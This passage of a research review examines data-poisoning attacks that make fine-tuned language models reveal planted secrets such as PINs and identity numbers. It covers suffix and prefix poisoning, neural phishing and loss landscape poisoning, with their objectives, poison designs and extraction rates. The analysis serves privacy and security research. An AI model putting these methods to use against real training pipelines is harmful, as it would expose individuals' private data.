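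The need for consistency also limits where suffix poisoning could work. A form that everybody fills in has the same text before every person's PIN. If the training data contains a thousand people's records, that one prefix already has a thousand different continuations, much like the varied poisons that made the attack less effective. In the experiment, each prefix preceded only one secret. A real attacker would need a prefix they could find out but no other record shares, such as the victim's name and address on a form where these come directly before the PIN.

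A later result seems to conflict with this one. In the near-duplicate experiments described above, passages that shared the target's opening and then continued differently did not make membership inference on language models any easier. Consistency may also help explain this. If those endings differed from one another, the failure would fit the result of the test with varied suffixes. If the endings were the same, suffix poisoning may work less well on ordinary prose than on numbers in a fixed format.

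### Choosing the text before the secret

An attacker who uses prefix poisoning chooses the text before the secret and does not have to insert wrong continuations. Tramèr and colleagues tested which prefixes help by comparing five kinds, with five examples of each, against ordinary sentences from WikiText.

| Text before the secret | Exposure compared with ordinary sentences |
|---|---|
| Source code | higher |
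| Random tokens | higher |
| A random start, then the least likely token at each step | higher |
| Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Hebrew or Arabic | no increase |
| A random start, then the most likely token at each step | no increase |

Exposure was higher where the model had difficulty predicting the next token. It was not enough for a prefix to look odd to an English reader. The five foreign languages all appear in some of the Wikipedia articles in the training data, which may be why they had no effect. Source code, by contrast, was out of place in the training data.

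Unlike label flipping, which changes only the data around the target, prefix poisoning makes the victim's own record an outlier.

*The Canary's Echo* (2025), which studies leaks through synthetic text generated by a language model, also starts from the finding that models are more likely to memorise canaries with high perplexity (text that a model predicts badly). But it notes that such canaries are less useful to an attacker who sees only the generated text, because a model given ordinary prompts is unlikely to produce a passage that is strange from its first word, however well it has memorised it. The paper's canaries therefore begin like ordinary training data and become strange only later. Tramèr and colleagues avoid the problem because their attacker can type the strange prefix into the model and score what follows.

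Exposure also depends on whether the text before a secret contains the secret itself, as when a customer's message states a reference number and the reply repeats it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* tested this by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters, on questions from bank customers. The researchers planted four-digit codes in the replies. When the customer's message also contained the code, the median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances in training. When they blacked out the code in the message, the median reached the maximum of 13.3 bits by 16 appearances.

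The model learned to copy the code when it was visible, and it copied a substitute code just as readily. When the code was blacked out, the model could reduce its loss only by memorising which code belonged to which customer. A third version replaced each digit with the name of a fruit, using a rule that also depended on the previous digit. The code was still recoverable in principle, and exposure was generally between the levels in the other two versions.

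A template that repeats the secret would therefore do little for an attacker if training counts only the second occurrence. In this kind of fine-tuning, the model trains only on the reply, with the customer's message as context. The GPT-2 models, by contrast, trained on every token, so a secret's first occurrence would count as well.

### What the 39-fold saving requires

An attacker who chooses the prefix and inserts 64 copies of it followed by zeros cuts the median number of guesses 39-fold, from 9,018 to 230. An attacker who knows the prefix but can't choose it gains only the 1.8 bits of average exposure from suffix poisoning, which corresponds to 3.5 times fewer guesses. Control over the prefix adds another 2.2 bits, bringing the total reduction to 16-fold.

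The factors of 39 and 16 both correctly describe the same attack, though 39 makes it look stronger. Average exposure rises from 7.4 to 11.4 bits, which means the corresponding rank falls by a factor of 16, from 5,900 to 370. The median rank falls by a factor of 39, from 9,018 to 230. Without poisons, some secrets are already badly exposed and raise the average exposure, so the median rank is higher than the average implies. With poisons, some secrets remain well hidden and lower the average exposure, so the median rank is lower than the average implies.

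The starting point of 9,018 guesses already includes the shadow models. Without them, the average exposure is 3.1 bits, which corresponds to a rank above 100,000. The strongest attack raises the average exposure by 8.3 bits over the simplest, a factor of about 300 in rank, and slightly more than half of those bits come from calibration.

Average exposure would also rise if an attack cut the guesses needed for some secrets from 200,000 to 100,000, but this would not help an attacker who has to try the guesses one by one. Tramèr and colleagues therefore counted how many secrets the attacker finds within a fixed number of guesses. The combined attack found more secrets at every limit. With 100 guesses it found 42% of them, compared with 10% without poisoning.

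Even so, it missed 58% of them within that number of guesses. If a bank blocked a card after three wrong PINs, the attacker would fail at least that often. The ranking is much more dangerous if the attacker can test guesses without limit, for example against a stolen file that the secret unlocks.

### Knowing only the end of the prefix

Few attackers will know all 500 characters before a secret. Tramèr and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with an attacker who knows only the last $n$ tokens of the prefix. This attacker inserts those $n$ tokens and a wrong continuation 64 times, and later queries the model with the same $n$ tokens.

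Exposure rose steadily with $n$. Poisoning began to help once the attacker had more than eight tokens, or about six English words. Longer prompts also extract more memorised text from unpoisoned models, so part of the rise is not due to poisoning.

The attacker in this test chose the six required words as well as knowing them. The test used the combined attack, and the attacker controlled only the end of the prefix. It therefore covers someone who writes the last line of a form, or the last message before the victim's reply. It does not cover someone who knows the last few words of a text but cannot influence it, and so can use only suffix poisoning. This second kind of attacker is more common in practice, and the experiment did not measure how much of the prefix they would need to know.

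### Poisoning without shadow models

An attacker without shadow models has to rank the values by the target model's loss alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that poisoning raised this attacker's average exposure from 3.1 to 7.3 bits, almost exactly what an attacker with shadow models achieves without poisoning.

They do not state which poisons they used to get the 7.3 bits, but they compare this figure with the 11.4 bits that an attacker gets from poisons and shadow models together. The 11.4 bits come from the combined attack, so the 7.3 bits very probably also require control over the prefix. The figure is therefore not evidence that suffix poisoning alone can replace shadow models.

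| | Without shadow models | With shadow models |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 3.1 bits | 7.4 bits |
| Poisoning, probably of both kinds | 7.3 bits | 11.4 bits |

The gains from shadow models and poisoning are nearly additive, since shadow models raise exposure by 4.3 bits without poisoning and 4.1 bits with it. If poisoning only corrected for common numbers such as 123456, as shadow models do, an attacker who already had shadow models would gain little from it. They gain four bits, so the poisons must be doing something else, presumably strengthening the secret's own effect on the model.

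With photographs, poisoning made shadow models nearly unnecessary. With text, an attacker who gives them up still needs about 17 times as many guesses.

Tramèr and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that attackers could replace shadow models with existing public language models, which might reduce the computation needed. A public model would provide the ordinary likelihood of 123456. But it would not have trained on the attacker's poisons, so it could not correct for any effect they have on the scores of other values, such as numbers that begin with zeros. Tramèr and colleagues did not test this substitute together with poisoning.

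### How far the result carries

The experiment used one family of small models, one small collection of text and one kind of secret. In later attacks on larger models, Al Mamun and colleagues extracted planted secrets from models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Furukawa and Oprea raised near-verbatim extraction of training questions from 2.4% to 8.4% on a 14-billion-parameter model. Both attacks used other kinds of poison, so neither shows whether a run of zeros after the prefix would still add 1.8 bits on a current model.

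Six-digit numbers are also a convenient choice because the attacker knows the exact format and can list every value. No such list exists for a password or a sentence from a medical record. The experiment did not measure how exposure changes with the length of the secret.

The attacker also needs the model's loss on a million candidates for each secret. Suffix poisoning would probably hinder an attacker who sees only generated text, because it makes the model more likely to write zeros. The true secret ranks higher among the candidates, but its absolute probability, which determines how often it is sampled, falls. Label flipping has the same weakness when a classifier returns only its top answer.

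Tramèr and colleagues wanted to know how bad the leak could get and left hiding the poisons to later work. Sixty-four copies of the same 500 characters, each with zeros at the end, are easy to find by searching for repeated text, and many developers routinely remove duplicates from their training data. Giving each copy a different random ending would make the copies less alike, but that variation made the attack less effective than no poisoning.

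Each model contained 45 canaries, and Tramèr and colleagues do not say whether they poisoned all 45 prefixes in the same run. If they did, this could have affected the results, because 64 poisons per canary would have come to 2,880 copies, or about 13% of the dataset instead of the 0.3% for a single canary. For photographs, they repeated the experiment with fewer targets to check that the attacks were not helping one another, but they report no such check for text.

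The experiments in *Unmasking the Secret Code* suggest it would have been worth doing. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on screenshots with planted codes. A code that appeared only once had a median exposure of 4.1 bits. This rose to 7.0 bits when they added other planted codes that appeared 8 or 16 times each, without changing the first code or its position in training. For codes that appeared twice, the median rose from 10.0 bits to the maximum of 14.3.

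Timing had an even larger effect. In GPT-OSS-20B, codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.7 bits if they came early in training and 13.3 bits if they came late, when the learning rate (the size of each training step) stayed constant. When the learning rate shrank towards the end, as it does in many real training runs, the order reversed, with 8.8 bits for early codes and 1.3 bits for late ones. An attacker who only contributes data usually cannot control these conditions, which can change exposure by several times the 1.8 bits from suffix poisoning.

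These were audits with no attacker, and the added codes were ordinary canaries, not designed to expose the others. They had their own screenshots and values, and shared only the general form of the task with the code whose exposure they raised. An attacker who could produce the same effect on purpose would not need to know the victim's prefix.

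## Neural phishing: poisons written without knowing the prefix

In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, planting other codes unintentionally made a secret easier to extract. Panda and colleagues tried to produce such an effect on purpose. In their attack, neural phishing, the attacker inserts a few dozen ordinary-looking sentences that end in made-up numbers, and the model then memorises other people's numbers more readily. The attacker doesn't know the secret and needs at most a rough idea of the text before it.

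In suffix poisoning, the attacker needs the model's probabilities for a long list of candidates. In neural phishing, the attacker sees only the model's text output, as any chatbot user does, and succeeds only if that output contains the whole secret.

### The three phases

1. **Poisoning.** The attacker writes a short text, adds a phrase that announces some kind of personal information, such as a card number or a password, and ends with invented digits. Between ten and a hundred such poisons go into the training data.
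2. **Fine-tuning.** A company trains the model on its own documents, one or two of which contain the secret. The attacker controls nothing here, including when the secret appears.
3. **Querying.** The attacker types the text that came before the secret, or something like it, and reads what the model writes next.

The attacker might insert the poisons through conversations that a company trains on, through a web page that a developer will scrape, or by taking part in federated learning. In an earlier workshop paper, *Teach GPT To Phish*, Panda, Zhang and colleagues described a company that fine-tunes a model on private data and also keeps improving it with human feedback.

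In the standard experiment, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Enron emails in batches of 64. Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers published saved copies from throughout pretraining. They put one poison in each batch, so 50 poisons took 50 consecutive training steps. The secret, a random 12-digit number, then appeared twice, 100 steps apart. They repeated this at least 100 times for each setting, each time with a new model, new poisons and a new secret. The secret extraction rate is the share of runs in which the model wrote all 12 digits correctly.

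### Ten per cent against zero

In the simplest version, the researchers drew the poisons at random from a stock of everyday messages. A poison might describe a shopping trip and end in an invented bank account number, while the victim's record described something else and ended in a card number. Fifty of these poisons let the attacker extract the secret in 10% of runs, compared with none without poisoning.

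Panda and colleagues point out that a blind guess would succeed once in a trillion attempts. The unpoisoned model is the better comparison because it also trained on the secret twice. If they ran it 100 times, its true success rate could have been as high as about 3% without producing any successes, so the poisons raised the rate at least severalfold.

But the unpoisoned model may have memorised something about the secret even though its extraction rate was zero. The canary experiments of 2018 showed that a model can rank a secret first out of a billion values and still write something else. Panda and colleagues counted only what the model wrote and did not report exposure. The poisons may have made the model memorise the secret more firmly, or made it more likely to write out digits it had already partly memorised. In the second case, an attacker who can see probabilities would gain much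 less from the poisons.

The baseline also depends on the kind of secret. *PII-Scope* (2024) tested extracting email addresses from fine-tuned models without any poisoning, and even a simple attack with a fixed question template recovered more than half. A model can often guess an email address from its owner's name, but nothing in the surrounding text helps it guess 12 random digits.

The 10% figure understates the leak in one respect. In many runs that Panda and colleagues counted as failures, the model wrote the first six to nine digits correctly and then repeated them in place of the rest. Nine correct digits leave only a thousand possible values, and the repetition helps the attacker guess where the correct digits end. If the secret is a card number, its checksum rules out most of the remaining values.

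### A habit of memorising

Suffix poisoning makes the model confident in one wrong continuation of one known prefix, so the secret stands out as a contradiction. Panda and colleagues propose that in neural phishing, the model instead learns from the poisons to memorise the digits that follow a certain kind of phrase, and then does the same when it trains on the victim's record.

The random poisons support this, because they share no particular sentence with the record. The effect also carried over between kinds of information. Poisons that ended in a general invitation to get in touch, followed by digits, helped extract card numbers.

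Most experiments used identical copies of one poison. As the number of copies grew, the extraction rate rose and then fell, because after too many copies the model had memorised the poison's fake number and output that instead of the secret. This would not matter to an attacker who ranks candidate secrets, but the attacker here sees only the model's output.

Panda and colleagues solved the problem by adding the word "not" just before the fake digits in the poison. The extraction rate then kept rising up to 500 poisons, the most they tried. They describe the word as an instruction to the model. It may also have worked in a simpler way, by making the text before the fake digits differ from the text before the real ones, so that the model could associate each number with its own wording. If so, some other word might work equally well. They called the design their first attempt and expected better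 ones to extract more.

Neural phishing worked less well when the fake digits were all zeros than when they were random, whereas zeros were the best choice in the GPT-2 experiment. Panda and colleagues do not explain this, but it fits their account of the mechanism, because a model can learn to write a run of zeros without learning to memorise random digits.

The best evidence that such a habit affects memorisation itself, and not only what the model writes, comes from *Unmasking the Secret Code*, which found that a secret's exposure rose when other planted codes surrounded it. The paper studied a different model and task, so this result supports the mechanism but doesn't confirm it for Panda and colleagues' poisons.

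### What a rough idea of the record is worth

An attacker will often know something about the victim's record. Chat services, for example, may put a short description of the user at the top of each conversation. Panda and colleagues therefore used an invented user biography as the prefix and varied how closely the attacker's poisons resembled it.

| Poisons | What the attacker has to know about the record | Secret extraction rate |
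|---|---|---|
| 50 random everyday messages | almost nothing | 10% |
| Copies of a biography of Alexander Hamilton | that it contains a biography | up to 40% |
| 25 copies of the victim's exact prefix, with "not" added | everything except the digits | about 67% |

Hamilton was an eighteenth-century American statesman, and his biography had little in common with the victim's except that both were biographies. Generic biographies of a man and a woman were closer to the victim's text, both in wording and by a standard measure of similarity in meaning, but they worked no better. According to the appendix, the words before the digits in all three biographies described a different kind of number from the one in the victim's record, so a shared phrase cannot explain their success. The test used only one victim biography, so it is weak evidence about which features of a poison matter.

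Panda and colleagues give the highest rate as 80% in the conference abstract and 50% in another version of it. To get near 80%, an attacker must know much more about the record than the attacker who uses random poisons does.

### Repetition, length and size

Panda and colleagues also measured how the extraction rate depends on the secret and the model. The poisons in these tests began with the victim's exact prefix, though this is clear only from the appendix. The trends may well hold for an attacker who knows less, but the percentages don't apply to that case.

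When the secret appeared twice in the fine-tuning data instead of once, the extraction rate rose by about 20 percentage points, and often more than doubled. In a later test, the rate kept rising up to five appearances. Two appearances 100 steps apart also gave a higher extraction rate than two close together.

Longer secrets were harder to extract, but far less so than the number of possible values would suggest. A 21-digit number has a billion times as many possible values as a 12-digit one. The attack extracted 21-digit numbers at most 1% of the time if they appeared once, but nearly 20% of the time if they appeared twice. Length matters less than the number of values would suggest because the model writes a memorised number one piece at a time and doesn't search through all the values. If it gets each digit right 93% of the time, it will write a 12-digit number correctly 42% of the time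 and a 21-digit number 22% of the time.

The extraction rate also increased with model size across models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Panda and colleagues expected much larger models to be even more vulnerable, but lacked the resources to test any.

Models with more pretraining also leaked more. Given enough poisons, a model that had completed all 143,000 pretraining steps memorised the secret better than a copy saved at step 50,000. Fine-tuning on clean emails for a thousand steps before the poisons had a similar effect. Panda and colleagues think that size, pretraining and early fine-tuning all help the attack because a model that already predicts ordinary text well has little left to learn from it, and so learns the poisons and the secret faster.

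### How long the habit lasts

If an attacker poisons the pretraining data, the model may train on a lot of clean data between the poisons and the secret. To simulate this, Panda and colleagues trained a saved copy of the model on 50 poisons, then on Wikipedia text for a varying number of steps, and then on the secret.

With the copy from step 50,000, the attack still extracted 30% of secrets after 10,000 clean steps, and some even after 100,000. With the fully pretrained model, the rate after 10,000 steps was just under 10%. More pretraining makes a model easier to attack straight away, but the learned behaviour fades sooner. The researchers attribute the slower fading in the less trained model to its having more capacity left to absorb lasting behaviour.

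With the fully pretrained model, the extraction rate was higher after a moderate number of clean steps than after none, probably because the model forgot the fake digits but kept the habit. With the less trained model, adding more poisons could reduce the extraction rate. The extra poisons made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, so clean training then made larger corrections, which erased more of what the poisons had taught it.

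All these poisons again contained the victim's exact prefix. When Panda and colleagues repeated the test with random poisons, even a short wait reduced the extraction rate, because the model quickly lost the habit. They have shown that an attacker needs little knowledge of the prefix and that the habit can last for thousands of steps, but not that it lasts that long when the attacker knows little of the prefix. The Hamilton biography falls between these two cases, but they did not report how long its effect lasts.

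The simulated pretraining also made the attack easier than real pretraining would. The 50 poisons appeared in consecutive steps and made up one in 64 of the examples in those steps. If an attacker scattered them over 100,000 steps, the model would train on one about every 2,000 steps, and a learned behaviour that fades quickly could not build up. Each clean step also covered only 64 passages. Developers of large models train on far more text per step, so 10,000 steps in this experiment contain much less clean text than 10,000 steps of their pretraining.

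### How long the secret lasts

After training on the secret, the model gradually forgets that too. In most experiments, Panda and colleagues assumed that the attacker could try to extract the secret at every training step. They did this to save computation, and acknowledge that it is unrealistic, because an outsider normally gets access only when the company releases the finished model.

In one test, the model trained on the secret and then on clean data before the attacker's first query. With 100 poisons, extraction still worked well after 400 clean steps, but the extraction rate had fallen to zero by 1,000.

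Whether a real attacker would reach the model before it forgets a secret depends on the size of the fine-tuning dataset. Suppose a company trains for 5,000 steps and passes over its data once. If the model remembers a secret for 400 to 1,000 steps, only secrets seen in the last 8% to 20% of the run are at risk. But fine-tuning datasets often contain only thousands of examples, as Furukawa and Oprea note. Three passes over 5,000 examples in batches of 64 take about 235 steps, so at the end the model would still remember a secret from the first batch, and would have trained on that secret three times.

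Querying the model at many points in training also gives the attacker more chances to extract the secret. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (2024) gives an idea of the gain without poisoning. In its tests on 2,000 pieces of personal information that the models had trained on, the best single setup recovered 22.16%, while an attacker who could query copies of the model from different points in training recovered 33.07%. The gain could be larger in neural phishing, because the model forgets the secret so quickly that a query a few hundred steps later may fail to recover it.

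In an experiment with ten secrets, Panda and colleagues found that the model's memory lasted longer. After 4,000 clean steps, the attacker could still extract at least one secret in more than 20% of runs, but after 10,000 it could extract none. This attacker had far more resources, with 100 poisons for each secret, near-exact knowledge of every prefix, and up to 100 attempts on the model. Extracting at least one of ten secrets is also easier than extracting a particular one. If the ten were independent, a chance of about 2.2% for each would give a 20% chance of extracting at least one.

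### Queries that only resemble the prefix

So far, the attacker has mostly queried the model with the exact text that preceded the secret, which requires knowing that text. Panda and colleagues therefore changed ten details of the biography in the query, including the person's name, age, job, employer and city, and found that the extraction rate went up.

They see this as confirmation that the model had learned the secret itself rather than just a fixed sequence leading from one prefix to one number. The poisons may also have contributed to the result. If they used the same biography as the victim's record, the exact prefix was tied to both the fake number and the real one, and changing the details may have made the model less likely to produce the fake one. The attack also worked when the poisons differed from one another in the same ten details, so the attacker doesn't need to insert identical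 text.

An attacker can also send 100 altered versions of the prefix and take the number that the model outputs most often. This helped most when some time had passed since the model trained on the secret, and it kept the extraction rate higher after 400 clean steps. It could not recover a secret that the model had forgotten by step 1,000.

A model that gives the correct number in response to the wrong name both helps and hinders an attacker who wants one particular person's number. The main experiments had only one secret in the data, so any query that looked like a biography could lead only to that number or to the fake one. A company's records might contain a thousand biographies in the same format, each with its own number. A model that gives the same number for every name would not reveal whose it is, and might confuse the numbers with one another. In the test with ten secrets, the attacker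 extracted about five with high success, but the test doesn't show whether the attack could tell similar records apart, because each prefix had its own structure and most introduced a different kind of information.

### The order of the training data

In every experiment, the poisons came before the secret. Panda and colleagues name this as a limitation because a similar poison that arrives afterwards may make the model forget the secret. They did not test a shuffled dataset. If a company shuffles its fine-tuning data, about half of the poisons will come after any given secret, and with several passes over the data, the model will alternate between seeing poisons and seeing the secret.

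The proposed remedy is to poison only the pretraining data, which always comes before the fine-tuning data. This requires the poisons' effect to last until fine-tuning, and random poisons did not have such a lasting effect. An attacker who knows almost nothing about the record therefore has two poor options, since poisons in the fine-tuning data may come too late and the effect of poisons in the pretraining data may fade too soon. Poisoning the pretraining data becomes much more promising when the attacker has a better idea of the prefix.

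### Later work

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of neural phishing. Panda and colleagues did not release their code, citing concerns about responsible disclosure, so anyone repeating the experiments would have to rebuild them from the paper. Furukawa and Oprea cite the attack but compare their own with a tampered base model. Al Mamun and colleagues do not compare theirs with neural phishing either, so it is unknown which of these attacks would extract more from the same model and data.

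*Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to model merging, in which people combine the weights of several models into one. The attacker trains a model to reveal private data in response to certain instructions, then offers it to others in the hope that someone will merge it with a model trained on real private data. Because this attacker controls a whole model, we cannot tell from the results whether a few dozen sentences would be enough.

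The closest recent evidence, on recall, comes from *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026). The paper took three models of 8 to 671 billion parameters that had memorised email addresses from the Enron corpus, and trained them on factual tasks that contained no personal data. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Afterwards the models revealed more of the addresses. They never produced any of a set of decoy addresses they had not trained on, so they were recalling real ones and not just guessing more often.

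That training came after the models had memorised the addresses, whereas Panda and colleagues inserted their poisons before the secret. The result shows that harmless data can make a model reveal more of what it already stores, even if the model has far more than the 6.9 billion parameters that Panda and colleagues could test. This makes it more plausible that neural phishing succeeded partly by improving recall of secrets that the unpoisoned model had also memorised.

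## Loss landscape poisoning: raising the loss on neighbouring values

Neural phishing can work for an attacker who barely knows the prefix, but its random poisons extracted the secret in only 10% of runs. Al Mamun and colleagues study an attacker who knows the prefix exactly, and report much higher extraction rates. In loss landscape poisoning, the attacker trains the model to assign a low probability to other values after the prefix, so that the victim's secret is the only likely continuation. The attacker then prompts the model with the prefix and reads the secret from its output.

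The name comes from picturing the loss on each possible value as a height in a landscape. The attack raises the loss on values around the secret, while the victim's own training lowers the loss on the secret itself.

### Two opposing forces

Suppose a company's training data contains a sentence that names an employee and ends with her nine-digit social security number. The attacker knows everything in the sentence except the number. They add copies that end in random numbers and arrange for training to raise the loss on these decoys. The company's training still lowers the loss on the true number whenever it processes the real record.

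In the simplest version, the attacker can change the objective, which is the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in D_b}\mathcal{L}(f, y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \alpha\sum_{(x,s'_j)\in D_p}\mathcal{L}(f, s'_j \mid x)$$

$D_b$ is the ordinary training data, including the secret, and $D_p$ is the set of poisons, each made of the prefix $x$ and a decoy $s'_j$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the attack. Because of the minus sign, training lowers the total by raising the loss on the decoys. $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the whole continuation, so a probability of 0.07 corresponds to a loss of 2.7 and 0.92 to a loss of 0.08.

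Taking probability away from a hundred decoys frees almost none for the secret, because they are a tiny fraction of the billion possible nine-digit numbers. Al Mamun and colleagues argue that the poisoning raises the secret's exposure because the model has to memorise the secret to give it a low loss while giving similar values a high one. They do not derive this, but the arithmetic of a single digit shows how it could happen.

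Imagine a model that predicts one digit at a time, and ten decoys whose first digits are 0 to 9. Raising the loss on a decoy pushes the score of its first digit down, and pushes the score of every token up in proportion to that token's current probability. For a digit with probability $p$, the ten pushes add up to

$$10p - 1$$

This is zero if all ten digits are equally likely. If the victim's record has already raised the probability of the secret's first digit to $p = 0.2$, the decoys raise it further and lower the probability of every digit below 0.1. The decoys therefore widen any lead the secret already has, even though the attacker doesn't know which digit is ahead. The calculation is less informative about later digits because few decoys begin with the same digits as the secret, so the effect depends on how the model generalises from other numbers.

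Ordinary training on the same ten numbers would reverse the sign, giving $1 - 10p$, which shrinks any lead. This fits the 2022 GPT-2 experiment, where copies of the prefix with varied wrong continuations made the secret harder to find.

In an earlier attack, described in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018), a participant in federated learning raises the model's loss on a record they already have. If another participant is training on that record, the loss abruptly drops again, which reveals that the record is in the training data. Al Mamun and colleagues instead raise the loss on wrong values, so the attacker can search for a value without having seen it before.

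Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method in *Forget to Flourish*. Developers often train on slightly altered copies of their data to stop a model from memorising the originals. Rashid and colleagues reasoned that raising the loss on altered copies should make a model memorise the originals more, so they raised it in a base model before the victim fine-tuned it. They also limited how far the loss on ordinary text could rise, because raising loss without restriction can ruin a model and reveal the attack.

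### The loss ratio

Al Mamun and colleagues measure the depth of the pit by comparing the loss on the secret $s$ with the average loss on the values around it:

$$r = \frac{\mathcal{L}(f, s \mid x)}{\text{average of } \mathcal{L}(f, s' \mid x) \text{ over neighbouring values } s'}$$

They plotted this ratio for every run and found that it cleanly separated successful extractions from failed ones, with the successes clustered between 0.01 and 0.06. They conclude that the attack depends on the gap between the secret and its neighbours, and that a high loss on the neighbours is not enough. They also base on this gap their claim that an attacker can find the secret even in a model trained with differential privacy.

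The clean separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the numerator is the loss on the secret, which is itself a measure of success. A model that knows only that nine random digits follow the prefix gives each possible number a loss of about 20.7. If it has also memorised one number and assigns it a probability of 0.5, the loss on that number is 0.69 and the ratio is 0.03. That is in the middle of the successful range, even though no poisoning has raised the loss on the other numbers. A low ratio shows that the model has memorised the secret, but showing that the attack caused this requires comparing models trained with and without the poisons.

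### Control over the training objective

Al Mamun and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker controls the training objective. They trained GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, on Wikipedia text and a set of records containing personal information. Without the attack, the model gave a planted social security number a probability of 0.07. With 100 decoys and the altered objective, it gave the same number a probability of 0.92.

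They then attacked 100 secrets at once in nine models and counted how many had a probability above 0.5. If a complete secret number has a probability above 0.5, so does each token in it, so anyone who has the model generate the most likely token at each step will get the secret. The table also includes the two other attackers, one who can only add data and one who takes part in federated learning.

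| Model | No attack | Altered objective | Data only | One federated client in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) | 0% | 99% | 54% | 85% |
| GPT-2 Small (124 million) | 0% | 100% | 57% | 93% |
| GPT-Neo (125 million) | 0% | 100% | 60% | 94% |
| Pythia (160 million) | 0% | 100% | 64% | 96% |
| OPT (250 million) | 0% | 100% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 1% | 100% | 76% | 100% |
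| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 0% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

The "no attack" column gives results for ordinary centralised training. In federated learning without an attack, the figure was 3% for OPT, 7% for GPT-2 Medium and zero for the other models.

These percentages come from probabilities that the researchers calculated for secrets they already knew. They also report a looser threshold of 0.1, at which ten samples would contain the secret about 65% of the time. An attacker at that threshold might still see several different numbers and have to work out which is real.

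The altered objective changed the average score on six standard reasoning tests by about two percentage points at most, so a company that checked only general performance would probably miss the attack. The attack also worked on three models that accept images as well as text, which Al Mamun and colleagues fine-tuned on a collection that included medical forms. The extraction rate rose from 1–7% to 91–100%.

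Someone who can rewrite a company's training objective could often just copy the training data, so the attack makes sense only for someone who can change training but cannot get the data out. Al Mamun and colleagues acknowledge that this much access to training may be unrealistic outside federated learning. The experiment is most useful as a demonstration of the mechanism under ideal conditions.

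Loss landscape poisoning raises the secret's absolute probability, so an attacker who sees only the model's text can extract it. The attacker also doesn't have to list the possible values, which would matter for a 16-digit card number. Suffix poisoning instead makes the model less likely to write the secret, and the attacker has to rank a long list of candidates by their probabilities.

### The same effect from data alone

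An attacker who can only contribute data needs poisons that raise the loss on the decoys under ordinary training. Training on an example lowers the loss on that example, but it also changes the model's behaviour on other text, and the attacker can exploit this side effect.

Training on an example moves the model's weights in the direction that lowers the loss on that example. The gradient gives this direction. Al Mamun and colleagues put a short string of extra tokens $q$ in front of the prefix, and search for the string that minimises

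$$1 - \cos\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}(\tilde f, s' \mid q + x),\; -\nabla\mathcal{L}(\tilde f, s' \mid x)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if two directions agree and −1 if they are opposite. With a good match, the step that teaches the model to write the decoy after the extra tokens and the prefix also makes the model less likely to write the decoy after the prefix alone. The attacker cannot see the victim's model, so they run the search on a surrogate model $\tilde f$ with the same architecture.

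The method, gradient matching, comes from work on images. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) used it to make newly trained classifiers misclassify a chosen picture. Searching for poisoned examples is harder with text, because an attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only swap one whole token for another.

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence that it can work on text. They taught language models to associate a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appeared in the training data. The poisons made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens and transferred to models trained from a different random start. However, Bouaziz and colleagues chose the response themselves and tested whether its tokens were among the model's 20 most likely predictions. They did not test whether such poisons can raise the loss around a value that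 the attacker doesn't know.

Al Mamun and colleagues checked this on one secret in GPT-2 Small. The loss on the decoys rose during ordinary training, as intended, and the secret's probability increased from 0.003 to 0.44. A probability of 0.44 would still count as a failure in the table above.

Without an attack, the same number in the same kind of model had a probability of 0.07 in the earlier experiment, 0.003 in this one and 0.002 in a later one. Al Mamun and colleagues do not explain the difference, which makes it nearly meaningless to compare how many times likelier each attack made the secret. The altered objective multiplied the probability by 13, while the weaker, data-only attack multiplied it by almost 150. The final probabilities are a better guide, and they are higher for the altered objective, as expected.

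The data-only attack succeeded against 54% to 76% of the 100 secrets in the smaller models and at least 98% in the Llama models. Size may not be the reason, because the researchers also fine-tuned the Llama models on different data and with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA usually reduces memorisation. Rashid and colleagues, for example, found that their attack extracted far less from a model fine-tuned with LoRA than from one fine-tuned in full. The paper doesn't explain why the data-only attack still succeeded almost every time on the Llama models.

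The paper's headline figures for the data-only attack are 86% for language models and 83% for models that also read images. The 86% equals the average over all nine language models at a threshold of 0.3, which lies between the paper's thresholds for weak and strong extraction, but it doesn't match the result for any single model. At 0.5 the average is 75%. The 83% is the lowest result among the three image-reading models at 0.5, and the other two reached 88% and 90%. The two headline figures are therefore different measures, although these discrepancies are small next to the gap between poisoned and unpoisoned models.

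The attacker also depends heavily on a good surrogate. If the extra tokens failed to reverse the effect of training, the poisons would be copies of the prefix followed by different random numbers, and poisons like these protected the secret in the GPT-2 experiment. Al Mamun and colleagues always used surrogates with the same architecture as the victim. Many companies don't reveal which base model they fine-tune, and an attacker who guessed wrong might make the secret safer.

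### Why 100 poisons work better than 50 or 500

In a test on a single secret, 50 poisons raised its probability only from 0.002 to 0.09. The attack worked best with 100 poisons and was weaker with 500 and 1,000.

Too few poisons don't raise the loss on the decoys enough to widen the secret's lead. Al Mamun and colleagues attribute the decline at 500 poisons to the loss on neighbouring values rising too far, which moved the loss ratio out of the successful range. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the neighbours' loss is the ratio's denominator, so raising it alone would have lowered the ratio and made the secret stand out even more.

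The secret's own loss must therefore have risen too, probably because the poisons share its prefix and format. Whatever makes hundreds of random numbers less likely after that prefix will also affect the real one. In the single-digit calculation, every decoy also raises the scores of tokens that are not digits. With enough decoys, the model may learn that no number belongs after the prefix, and one genuine record is too little to counteract that.

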